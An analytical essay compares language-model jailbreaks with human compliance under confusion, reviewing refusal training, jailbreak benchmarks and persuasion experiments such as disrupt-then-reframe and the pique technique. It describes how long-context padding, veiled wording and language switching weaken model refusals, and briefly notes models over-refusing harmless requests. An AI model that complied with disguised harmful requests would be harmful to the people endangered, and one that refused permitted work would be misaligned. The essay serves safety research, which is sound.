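# Do language model refusals fail like human compliance under confusion and cognitive overload?

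## What is being compared

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, including requests for help with building weapons or committing fraud. Doing what a request asks is called compliance, and psychologists use the word in the same sense for people. A model that refuses a plainly worded request will sometimes comply when the same request comes in an odd form or is surrounded by a lot of other material. People have a weakness that looks similar. When a request confuses them or something else takes up their attention, they sometimes agree to what they would normally decline. Whether these are the same kind of failure matters in practice, because remedies that work for people will work for models only if their underlying causes are similar enough.

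As a human example, Davis and Knowles (1999), in *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, offered note cards door to door in aid of a local charity. They gave the price as "300 pennies" and immediately added, "It's a bargain." The odd price is the disruption and the remark is the reframing. Using both, in that order, sold more cards than an ordinary pitch.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, with and without a large amount of surrounding text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to every request without the added text, but to only 55% when the same requests, still stated outright, sat inside about 64,000 tokens of other material (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the other models' results barely changed, and the average across all 15 was still 95%, so length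 alone does not generally undo refusals.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines pre-training as the stage in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. That data includes many examples of people refusing and giving in, but it doesn't determine which requests a model should decline. Developers set that policy afterwards. In safety fine-tuning, they train the model on additional data to make it safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's outputs, and training uses their judgements as a reward to make the kinds of output they prefer more likely.

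Refusal training applies these methods to the decision whether to answer a prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, describes it as teaching a model to answer fully if the prompt is safe and decline outright if it is not. For the models o1 and o3, OpenAI did this in two stages. Engineers first gave a model each prompt along with the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it, and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. They discarded examples whose answers a second model judged unsafe, then trained on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the trained model would apply the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions to refuse.

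With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began basing safety training on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is. Each answer to a safety-related prompt now gets two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for safety and *h* for helpfulness, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare "no" gets little because it doesn't help anyone. For a dangerous request, the highest reward goes to an answer that declines the dangerous part, explains why and offers something useful instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has sections on this method, called safe completions, and on jailbreaks, so both remain current. Because recent models often mix refusal with partial help, a study that looks only for a flat "no" will miscount refusals.

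Deployed products also contain filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The testing organisation SecureBio had access to several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. A product's refusal may therefore come from a filter, and only the model's own refusals are relevant to a comparison with human judgement.

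A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before it answers, whereas an ordinary model begins its answer straight after the prompt. The reasoning model's answer depends on those steps as well as on the prompt. It can use the steps to work out what a request is asking for and compare that with a policy. OpenAI designed the training of o1 and o3 to encourage this.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

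A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Identifying one therefore requires testing the plain request too, because the model might have answered it anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight models with publicly available weights, first as written and then altered with known jailbreak techniques, and judged both sets of answers by the same standard. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the relevant figure for jailbreaks is the increase of about 7.6 percentage points.

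Results varied widely around that average. The three smaller models lost about 21 points of safety on average, though that is a small sample to generalise from. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the automated judge, failure to understand the altered request, and refusals triggered by a request's resemblance to a jailbreak, whatever its content. An odd input can therefore make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

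The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. This rate depends heavily on how a study counts attempts. If a technique works one time in five, trying it once per request gives a rate near 20%, but trying it ten times per request and counting any success gives about 89%, provided the attempts are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that rates from different studies often do not support the comparisons people draw from them.

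The attack success rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. If the judge marks harmless answers as harmful, the rate goes up with no change in the model under test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately for this reason. The most common mistake is to count every answer that is not a refusal as compliance. Fu and colleagues avoided this by counting an attack as successful only when the judge gave the answer the top score on a five-point scale, which meant that it fulfilled the request.

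The distinction changes the conclusion in *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models working as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text. It reports that the refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10%. The model's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at the same length, so what would look like a collapse of safety from the refusal rate alone came when the model had largely stopped accomplishing anything, harmful or not. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from about 5% to about 40%, while its performance on harmless tasks halved. GPT-5 refused at a high and steady rate over the lengths tested. Note-card sales have no equivalent of a model that neither refuses nor completes the task, since a resident either buys the cards or does not.

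### What "confusing" can mean

Confusing input covers at least three situations, and much of the dispute over jailbreaks turns on which of them is at work.

Sometimes a person or model cannot tell what a request is. A person can still comply, as when a resident agrees to buy a box of note cards without working out that 300 pennies is three dollars, because agreeing doesn't require understanding the terms. But a model must identify a request to answer it correctly and in detail. Incomprehension alone can therefore explain useless answers and some refusals, but not a jailbreak that a strict judge scores as successful.

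In other cases the reader understands the request but has no capacity left to evaluate it. Someone doing mental arithmetic while a salesperson talks may follow every word without considering whether the offer is good. In psychology, cognitive load is the demand a task places on limited processing capacity, and overload occurs when demand exceeds capacity. *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to three kinds of language model input: switching between languages, veiled wording, and reasoning from effects back to causes. The term may be too strong, because veiled wording is not necessarily harder to process than plain wording and may get a model to comply only because it looks different.

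The remaining possibility is that the reader understands the request and has capacity to spare, but the request does not look like the kind that gets refused. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical information, which has both legitimate and dangerous uses. Both prompts were short and easy to follow, but one was worded slightly more suspiciously. The model refused the more suspicious prompt, and its written reasoning mentioned the safety policy. It answered the other in full, with reasoning that went straight to the technical problem. Results from Fu and colleagues suggest the same pattern for longer inputs. In texts of 64,000 tokens, the share of safe responses averaged 95% when harmful requests were stated outright but only 40% to 45% when they were merely implied, although models could generally work out harmless requests implied in the same way.

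A person can be in this position too, if they automatically say "no" to a familiar sales pitch but not to an unfamiliar one. Researchers disagree about whether people's refusals are habits of this kind or depend on a moment's thought that confusion interrupts.

Experiments are hard to interpret because a single input can have all of these effects at once. A long, dense prompt makes the request harder to find, takes more processing, and looks nothing like the blunt questions that a model learned to refuse. The price in pennies raises the same problem. It may leave the resident unsure of the cost, busy converting it, or without the usual signal that a sales pitch has begun. A result from either setting shows that the input worked, but not which of its properties caused the effect.

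### Grades of likeness

The claim that models fail "like" people can mean three things. The weakest is that both comply more often when a request is confusing. A stronger claim is that the same conditions raise and lower this effect in both. For example, if confusing wording makes people more compliant only when a reason to agree follows it, the same should hold for models. If extra load weakens refusals in one, it should also weaken them in the other with the wording held fixed. The strongest claim is that the same mechanism produces the failure in both, through corresponding steps from input to compliance.

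Sameness of outcome is poor evidence that models and people fail under the same conditions or for the same reasons, partly because a reply that can only be yes or no allows only one error for each kind of request, and very different faults can produce it. The same point comes up in debates over whether language models process language as people do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students pass the same exam, one by understanding the material and one by cheating. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) compares a bicycle and a racing car that both cover a thousand miles, one in days and the other in hours. The difference in travel time shows that they work differently, and evidence about the conditions under which refusals fail is likewise worth more than another demonstration that confusing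 prompts work.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models made the same choices as people, under some of the same conditions, but mostly without the mechanism proposed for people. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, with a cue that presented the purchase as either a treat or a routine matter. All 12 chose the premium version more often after the treat cue, as people do, and on average more than twice as often. According to the theory of human choice that the experiment drew on, the cue leads a person to put the purchase in a category, and the category makes them care less about price and more about quality. As the theory predicts, cues had the most effect where the category was ambiguous. But among the ten models that allowed the measurement, the weights on price and quality both changed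 in the direction the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Concluding that the models' mechanism mostly differs from the human one depends on the theory being right about people.

Even if models and people fail under closely matching conditions, that would not prove they fail through the same mechanism. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) considers two ways a model could acquire human errors of logic. It may copy them from the human text it learned from, or it may arrive at them independently, because a shortcut that usually works for people also helps to predict text. A model that copied well enough would make the errors in the same circumstances as people do. Distinguishing copying from a shared mechanism therefore requires evidence from inside the model, or a situation where the two explanations predict different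 behaviour.

### Three explanations of the model failures

According to the capacity view, an overloaded model has too little processing left to check a request. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (2024) attributes this to a limited working memory, which the model must divide among everything the prompt demands, so that answering from prior knowledge takes less effort than applying safety rules.

The recognition view is that refusal depends on cues in the input, which unusual input lacks. If so, load does not matter, and a short, easy prompt should get past a model as easily as a long, hard one if both look equally unlike the requests the model was trained to refuse.

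The learned-pattern view is that models reproduce human compliance from their training text, where people who are confused, rushed or worn down often give in. A model could then fail in much the same circumstances as a person without running short of any processing resource.

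## Human experiments on confusion and compliance

Most of the evidence that confusion makes people comply comes from field experiments in which a stranger makes a small request, usually for money. Researchers change a few words of the request and count how many people agree. These experiments measure how people behave when they don't know they're being studied, but a "yes" or "no" gives little evidence of their reasoning, so researchers still disagree about why the changed wording works.

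### Origins in hypnosis and action identification

Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, calls the American psychiatrist Milton Erickson the founder of modern hypnosis. Many of Erickson's clients wanted hypnosis because they thought it could help them, yet resisted it once the session began. In *The Confusion Technique in Hypnosis* (1964), Erickson described doing something puzzling before making a suggestion. Dolinski gives the example of a sudden, hard squeeze of the hand during the greeting, while Kardes, Fennis and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure*, mention unusual speech patterns and non sequiturs. The puzzle occupied the client's attention, which was supposed to make the suggestion harder to resist. Erickson was describing clinical experience, not a controlled comparison, and his clients had come to him for hypnosis.

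Davis and Knowles saw a similar conflict in residents approached by a door-to-door salesperson. A resident may want to help a charity and have some use for note cards, but dislike spending money or giving in to a salesperson. Psychologists call this an approach-avoidance conflict. Many sales techniques are meant to strengthen the wish to say yes, but Davis and Knowles also wanted to weaken the resistance.

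They also drew on action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people can describe the same action in many ways. A person hitting a nail with a hammer, for example, is also building a bookshelf. People usually prefer the more general description because it gives the purpose of what they are doing, but an interruption turns their attention to the details. In one experiment, people who drank coffee from ordinary cups tended to say that they were drinking coffee or getting some energy, while people whose cups weighed a pound were more likely to describe lifting the cup to their lips and swallowing. After an interruption, people can return to a general description, but it may not be the one they started with. A resident might at first see a sales call as a nuisance. An odd price would draw attention to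 the details of the offer, and a remark about a bargain would then supply a new way to think about the exchange.

Both ideas imply that an oddity followed immediately by a reason to agree should work better than the oddity or the reason alone. Davis and Knowles called this combination disrupt-then-reframe.

### The note-card studies

In the full script, the salesperson gave the price as 300 pennies, paused for about two seconds, then said, "That's three dollars. It's a bargain." Residents heard the price in dollars before they had to answer, so the technique can't depend on their failing to work out the cost. Other residents heard a script that left out the price in pennies, "It's a bargain," or both, or that reversed their order. The table gives the percentage who bought cards.

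| What the resident heard | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, then reframing | 65% | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| Ordinary price only | 35% | 25% | 30% | – |
| Ordinary price, then reframing | 35% | 30% | – | 50% |
| Disruption only | – | 35% | – | – |
| Reframing, then disruption | – | – | 25% | – |

In study 2, neither the odd price nor the remark about a bargain increased sales much on its own. Study 3 is the most informative of the four because it tested the order. Residents who heard the same two elements in reverse order bought no more cards than residents who heard an ordinary price. If the odd price had worked by making the salesperson seem amusing or memorable, the order should have mattered much less.

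Action identification theory offers an explanation. A resident who hears only an odd price soon recovers and goes back to asking why anyone would need these cards. If the reason to buy comes before the odd price, the resident hears it while still thinking about the sale in the original way.

Salespeople who knew which script was expected to work best may have delivered it with more conviction. To address this, each of the eight sellers in Study 4 learned only one script and did not know the others. A large gap between the scripts remained, but only a few sellers used each one, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the sellers.

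Davis and Knowles used small groups. *Disrupt Pique Technique* (Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues, 2024) gives the group size in study 2 as 20, and *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* (Feeley, Dietrich and Musone, 2014) cites Davis and Knowles as an example of research with as few as 20 people per group. In a group of 20, each person accounts for five percentage points, and the percentages in studies 1 and 3 are all multiples of five, which fits groups of that size there too. In study 2, the full script beat the ordinary price by 45 points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation) of about 17 to 73 points. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

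The same problem affects the finding that disruption alone does not work. The purchase rate was 10 percentage points higher with disruption alone than with the ordinary price, with a confidence interval from about −18 to 38. Davis and Knowles correctly reported no significant difference, but a study of this size could easily have missed a useful effect.

Later experiments used other requests and found a similar pattern. Dolinski describes one by Izabela Kubala (2002), in which a caller phoned residents of Wrocław, Poland, and asked them to take part in a survey. Some heard that it would last around 420 seconds, then that this was seven minutes, and then that it would only take a moment. This more than doubled their chance of agreeing. Kubala also tested the disruption alone, the reframing alone and the reverse order, and none differed significantly from an ordinary request.

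A disruption can work without numbers or mental arithmetic. In 2001, Knowles and two colleagues sold more cupcakes at a charity bake sale by calling them "halfcakes" before saying that they were delicious. Kardes and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which Knowles and Jay Linn advertised "mouthpaste" instead of toothpaste. Response times indicated that the odd word disrupted people's processing of the advertisement, which most of the field experiments only assume.

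All of these requests were small and harmless, and Davis and Knowles chose theirs assuming that most residents would partly want to agree. None of the experimenters asked people to do something they thought was wrong. This limits the comparison with language models, whose refusals matter most when a request is dangerous.

### Fewer objections, or an end to ambiguity

Fennis, Das and Pruyn, in *If you can't dazzle them with brilliance, baffle them with nonsense* (2004), proposed that a disruption interferes with counterarguing, or thinking of reasons against a message while receiving it. In one of their experiments, a woman in a city's main square offered passers-by lottery tickets for €3.50. She told some of them the price in euros and others that it was 350 eurocents, which she then converted to euros. She told everyone it was a bargain. About 25% of people who heard the price only in euros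 bought a ticket, compared with 43% of those who heard it in eurocents first.

People who had heard the price in cents also gave fewer arguments against buying, as the counterarguing explanation predicts. Fennis and colleagues treated this as indirect evidence, and they were right to, because people who have agreed to buy something have less reason to argue against it. Their having fewer objections could therefore be a result of complying as well as a cause.

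Another of their experiments used a request closer to one that people would normally turn down. A young man asked students to sign a petition for a €75 increase in their own tuition fees. For some students, he disrupted the request by first giving the sum as 7,500 eurocents. Some also answered a few questions about studying before the request. Everyone heard that the increase was a small investment. Dolinski reports that 63% signed with the disruption and 28% without it, and that 90% signed when the disruption followed the preliminary questions. The first two figures appear to be averages over students who did and did not get those questions. If the groups were equal in size, the disruption alone raised the signing rate from about 21% to about 36%. Signing did not itself raise anyone's fees, and students may not have expected the petition to succeed.

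Christopher Carpenter and Franklin Boster (2009) tested whether the quality of the reason matters. They asked students on a campus to complete a survey, and told some of them that it would take 1,200 seconds, then said 20 minutes. According to Dolinski, more students agreed after this disruption, and the technique worked no better with a good reason than with a poor one. This fits the idea that people accepted the reason without examining it, but does not explain why they would do so.

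Kardes and colleagues proposed an explanation based on need for closure, the desire for a firm answer combined with a dislike of ambiguity. Everyone has this need to some degree, but people in whom it is strong tend to seize on information that settles a question quickly and then stop considering alternatives. An odd price creates a small ambiguity, which these people find unpleasant and want to end. The salesperson then offers a clear statement with an obvious implication for what to do. On this account, they accept the reframing because it ends the ambiguity, whether or not it is a good reason to agree. People who don't mind ambiguity lack this motive. The account would also explain why the reverse order fails, since the reason to agree then comes before there is any ambiguity to end.

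The researchers first tested the basic effect in a European supermarket, where 147 customers were offered Christmas candy for one euro and all were told it was a bargain. Of those who first heard the price as 100 eurocents, 65% bought the candy, compared with 44% of the others.

The next experiment tested the role of need for closure. A man approached 155 students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and invited them to join a student interest group for three euros. Stating the fee first in cents raised the share who paid from 13% to 30%. The students then completed a questionnaire on their need for closure, and the researchers split them into two halves by score. In the half with the higher need for closure, this disruption raised compliance from 17% to 43%. In the other half, compliance rose from 9% to 16%, which was not statistically significant.

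This is good but not conclusive support for the closure account. Each of the four groups had only about 39 of the 155 students. Answers to the questionnaire's 20 items were rather inconsistent with one another, and the researchers chose the six items they based their analysis on after collecting the answers. That choice is defensible because scores on those six items correlated strongly (*r* = .79) with scores on the full 42-item questionnaire in their third experiment.

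That experiment also measured ambiguity. In it, 137 Indiana University students watched a video in which an actor argued for a $75 tuition increase. In one version, the actor gave the sum as 7,500 pennies, then as $75, and called it a really small investment. In the second, the actor left out the pennies. In the third, the actor gave the sum only in pennies and offered no reason. The students then rated how indecisive and uncertain they felt.

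Among students with a high need for closure, the average ambiguity score was 14.55 after the pennies alone, 11.46 after the version without pennies and 10.61 after the full sequence. The other students' scores did not differ significantly between versions. Support for the increase among students with a high need for closure was strongest after the full sequence and weakest after the pennies alone, so unresolved confusion went with more resistance. However, the students who heard only about the pennies had heard no reason to think the sum was small, which may account for some of their opposition. The most favourable group still rated its willingness to vote for the increase at 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 9, slightly on the side of voting against.

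Kardes and colleagues then tested whether the change in ambiguity accounted for the change in attitudes. The result fell just short of statistical significance. They had measured ambiguity only once, after the video, so they could not observe it rising with the disruption and falling with the reframing.

The note-card studies are also hard to explain with the closure account. In study 2, residents in the disruption-only group heard the price converted into dollars, which settled any doubt about the cost, yet their purchases hardly increased. The account therefore works only if residents were unsure whether to buy and the remark about a bargain settled that. The Indiana experiment did measure this kind of uncertainty, by asking students whether they were struggling with the decision.

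Kardes and colleagues argue that their results count against action identification theory. People with a high need for closure tend to keep their first view of a situation, so a technique that works by changing that view should affect them less, but it affected them more. The results are compatible with the counterarguing explanation, because a person who wants to resolve an ambiguity quickly may also stop looking for objections. But the closure account doesn't require overload. Converting 300 pennies into three dollars takes little effort, and a resident could be quite able to evaluate the offer and still prefer to settle the matter.

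### Odd requests and the refusal script

In the pique technique, the requester asks for an unusual amount, such as 37 cents, instead of a familiar one, and does not reframe the request. Michael Santos, Craig Leve and Anthony Pratkanis introduced it in 1994 in an experiment in which a young woman pretended to be a panhandler. Feeley and colleagues report that 23% of passers-by gave her money when she asked for a quarter or any change, and 37% did when she asked for 17 or 37 cents.

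Santos and colleagues explained this with a refusal script, a person's habitual "no" to a familiar kind of request. Someone who often hears requests for spare change can turn them down with little thought. A request for 37 cents doesn't fit the familiar pattern, so it may not trigger the habitual refusal. The amount is easy to understand, so if this explanation is right, a request can gain compliance just by being unfamiliar, without causing confusion or extra mental work.

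If this explanation is right, an oddity makes people think more about a request, rather than less as the counterarguing explanation implies. The evidence from the pique technique is mixed. In the street, 11% of people asked about the unusual request and 0.7% about the ordinary one, which suggests that the unusual request attracted attention. But when Santos and colleagues asked people in a laboratory to imagine the scene and write down their thoughts, the odd and ordinary amounts prompted the same thoughts, although more people said they would ask what the money was for when the amount was odd.

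Jerry Burger and colleagues (2007) ran a more direct test, which Dolinski describes. A requester asked passers-by for 37 cents, and those who asked why were told either that it was to buy a stamp or that it was "to buy some things". People who are thinking carefully should find the specific reason more persuasive. After hearing the specific reason, 87% gave money, compared with 70% after the vague one. The researchers concluded that the content of the reason did not matter, but with only about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. A second experiment led them to the same conclusion.

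The more striking difference was between people who asked a question and people who did not. Among those who heard the odd request and asked nothing, 26% gave money, not far above the 19% who gave after an ordinary request. Most of the technique's advantage came from the 30% who asked a question. Burger and colleagues suggested that even a brief exchange leads people to treat a stranger somewhat like an acquaintance, for whom they would normally do a small favour. If so, the odd amount interrupts one habit and the conversation triggers another, and people do little careful thinking at any stage. But the people who asked may already have been inclined to give. Feeley and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from the data whether people asked their question before or after deciding to give.

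### How well the results hold up

Lee and Feeley's *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* (2017) pooled earlier experiments and found that people complied significantly more often with odd requests than with ordinary ones. The technique worked better when the amount requested was small, when the requester gave a reason and when the experiment was in France.

The main meta-analysis of disrupt-then-reframe, published by Carpenter and Boster in 2009, covers 14 studies. According to Jacob and colleagues, the average effect in each of these two meta-analyses was larger than the effects other researchers had found for two better-known techniques. Foot-in-the-door begins with a small request and moves on to a larger one, while door-in-the-face begins with a large request that the person will probably refuse. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), Dillard, Hunter and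 Burgoon put their effects at *r* = .17 and .15, where *r* is the correlation between use of the technique and compliance, and zero would mean no relationship. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports door-in-the-face effects of .14 for agreeing to a request and .08 for carrying it out. Carpenter and Boster also found that disrupt-then-reframe worked better for non-profit causes than in sales, and that the requester's sex made no difference.

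An average over small studies is likely to be too high, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large difference, and significant results are easier to publish. Later results suggest that this inflated the early estimates. When Davis and Knowles compared the full script with one that used an ordinary price and the same reframing, the full script's advantage was 30 to 40 points. In later studies that made the same comparison, the advantage was about 18 points for lottery tickets, 21 for supermarket candy and 17 for the student membership fee. The change from charity to sales may explain some of the decline, but a true effect of around 15 to 20 points would fit most of the data.

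Feeley and colleagues ran three field experiments with requests for charity, and none produced a significant effect. Only the third included the full disrupt-then-reframe sequence. In that experiment, they stood outside an arts centre and asked people leaving a show for $3. After the disruption and reframing, 31.4% of 41 people gave, compared with 16.3% of 43 after an ordinary request. The difference of 15 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 33 points. The nonsignificant result is weak evidence against the technique, because the difference is close to those that Kardes and colleagues found with more people.

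Their results are stronger evidence against the pique technique. Across the three experiments, about 20% of people gave, whether they were asked for $3.00 (99 people) or $3.17 (96 people). With groups of that size, asking for $3.17 is unlikely to have a true advantage of more than about 11 percentage points, whereas Burger and colleagues had found an advantage of more than 20 for the technique. However, the sums were much larger than 37 cents, and the 2017 meta-analysis found a weaker effect for larger requests.

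Feeley and colleagues also suspected that many passers-by paid too little attention to notice the odd amount. In their first two experiments, more than half of the people who asked a question or made a comment gave money, compared with fewer than one in ten of the rest. The wording of the request did not significantly change how many people asked or commented. If they are right, people have to notice that a request is odd before it can interrupt a habitual refusal.

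Evidence from other countries suggests that the effect isn't confined to the United States. *Disrupt-Then-Reframe is in the Air* (2015) presents a French replication, following positive results in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland. The literature most needs a large preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and planned analysis published before data collection. Most of these studies predate the spread of preregistration, and even Jacob and colleagues (2024) do not mention preregistering theirs.

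Their experiment had larger groups than most of the early ones. Two male students asked 200 passers-by in a French street for money for a bus fare, with 50 people in each of four groups. When the student made an ordinary request for a few coins, 10% of people gave. This rose to 26% when he first pretended to lose track while adding up the amount on his fingers, 36% when he asked for 37 cents without the pretence, and 58% when he did both.

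The result for the counting alone seems to contradict Davis and Knowles, who found that disruption works only with a reframing. But their groups were too small to rule out an increase of 16 points, so the two results may be compatible. The French request also ended with a reason, the bus fare, which may have acted as a reframing after the student's muddled sums. Or the fumbling may have made him seem more sincere, and passers-by may have given out of sympathy. It remains unclear whether disruption alone makes people comply, so a model that complies after odd wording, with no added reason to agree, can't yet be said to differ from humans.

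## What dual-process theories predict about refusal

The counterarguing and refusal-script explanations differ on whether a disruption makes people think less or more. Dual-process theories describe when people rely on quick, cue-driven judgement and when they rely on slower, effortful judgement. They predict that distracted people will say yes only to some requests, depending on whether "no" is the quick answer or the one that takes thought. The common summary of these theories, that distracted people say yes, omits this condition.

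### Two models of persuasion

Suppose a volunteer stops a commuter outside a station and asks for $20 a month towards a new animal shelter. The volunteer explains that the nearest shelter is full and turns dogs away every week. The commuter also notices the volunteer's official-looking badge and friendly manner, which are poor evidence of whether the money would do any good.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980 to explain when people respond to arguments and when to such cues. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message and comparing them with what one already knows. A commuter who has time and cares about animals takes the "central route", asking whether a monthly gift would pay for more places and agreeing if the reasons are good. A commuter who is late or uninterested takes the "peripheral route" and relies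 on a cue such as the badge. People think hard only when they are both motivated and able to, and distraction makes them less able.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, also from 1980, makes a similar division. Systematic processing is careful thought about the reasons, while heuristic processing applies a simple learned rule, such as "official charities are honest". In this model people can do both at once, so the badge might lead the commuter to judge the volunteer's reasons more generously. People also stop thinking once they feel confident enough for the decision. A commuter would want more confidence before promising $20 a month than before handing over a coin.

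Neither model requires cues to favour agreement. A commuter who has met many street fundraisers may have learned the rule "people with clipboards want my money" and walk on without listening. Distraction should make a decision depend more on cues and less on reasons. It will raise compliance if the cues favour agreeing and careful thought would have led to a refusal, but it can lower compliance when it keeps the person from taking in a good argument for agreeing.

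### Distraction and the strength of arguments

Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock showed both effects in *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda* (1976). Students heard a message in favour of cutting tuition fees while keeping track of flashes on a screen, and more frequent flashes made the task more distracting. With little distraction, students agreed much more with strong arguments than with weak ones. Heavier distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less so.

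This result could reflect a switch from the central to the peripheral route, as a textbook figure, Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, presents it. It could also mean that distracted students did less of the same kind of thinking, which would make them worse at telling good arguments from bad too. Either way, the experiment doesn't support a general rule that distraction raises compliance. It suggests that distraction makes people more likely to agree to requests they ought to refuse, since the case for agreeing to those requests is weak.

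In *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, Albarracin and Wyer (2001) looked for the step in processing a message that distraction interrupts. They had 83 students read a newsletter in favour of new university exams. Some newsletters gave strong arguments, such as that graduates would earn higher starting salaries, and others gave weak ones, such as that increased anxiety would improve performance. Half the students read with quiet café noise in the background. The rest also heard a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female one.

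The conversation reduced the influence of argument quality on the students' attitudes. Distracted students relied more on their mood, which the researchers had influenced by first asking the students to write about a happy or infuriating experience. But they could still judge how likely and how desirable each promised outcome was. Albarracin and Wyer concluded that distraction had mainly stopped the students from combining those judgements into an overall opinion. If the same is true of requests, an overloaded person could recognise everything objectionable in a request and still fail to conclude that they should refuse.

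In a later experiment, 164 students had ten minutes to read the newsletter instead of five, and distraction no longer changed how much argument quality influenced them. This is some of the best evidence that time to think can undo the effect of distraction, but it is not conclusive because the two reading times came from separate experiments with different students. Even with the extra time, mood still influenced distracted students more than others.

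The elaboration likelihood model makes a related prediction about motivation, that people who enjoy thinking should respond more to the quality of arguments. Charles Ebersole and colleagues did not find this effect in *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated several psychology experiments at many universities. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu (2017) then found it when they followed the original method more closely, but not when they copied the conditions of the failed replication. The effect appears to be real but sensitive to details of the message and setting, so it is risky to assume that any demanding task will produce it.

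### Believing under load

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether people can understand a statement without initially believing it. Descartes thought people understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim includes believing it, and that disbelieving it is a further step. If that step takes effort, cognitive load should leave people believing things they know to be false.

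In the best-known of the experiments, participants read crime reports that scrolled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, reports that distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 when they made it seem less serious. The other participants' averages differed by only a year, at 7.03 and 6.03. Time pressure had a similar effect in another experiment, in which participants judged how much they liked a college student.

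If refusing a request works like disbelieving a statement, people initially accept the request, and cognitive load can keep them from then refusing it. This is only an analogy, though, because the commuter could believe everything the volunteer says about the shelter and still decline to pay.

Later results are mixed. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) ran a close copy of the experiment with 43 students. The false statements influenced the students' judgements, but load made no significant difference. The distracted students answered correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so it is unclear how much attention they gave the digit task, which weakens this evidence against Gilbert and colleagues. However, an earlier experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, with recorded reports and 74 students, produced the same result, and its distracted students counted most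 of the target words correctly. The negative finding therefore doesn't depend on the digit task alone.

In *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) showed 65 students trivia statements followed by "true", "false" or "uncertain", interrupted half the students while they read the labels, and then tested everyone's memory for the labels. If people treat statements as true by default, interruptions should damage memory only for "false". The interruptions damaged memory for both "true" and "false". In a second experiment with nonsense statements, they damaged memory only for "true".

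Part of the original effect may come from guessing. People who forget a label may guess "true", since most of what others tell them is true. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, argue that offering participants only "true" and "false" compromises the evidence. Nadarevic and Erdfelder describe a later experiment in which load increased "true" answers only when participants had no "unsure" option. The compliance experiments have the same weakness, because a distracted passer-by who wants to decide later must still either give money or walk on.

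Other evidence fits the idea that rejecting a claim takes more effort than accepting it. In one experiment from *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, fact-checks confirming true claims raised belief in them about equally with and without cognitive load, but fact-checks rejecting false claims lowered belief in them only without load. The philosophical essay *Belief* also defends the idea, and a 2026 paper, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, treats it as a key account of how people evaluate claims.

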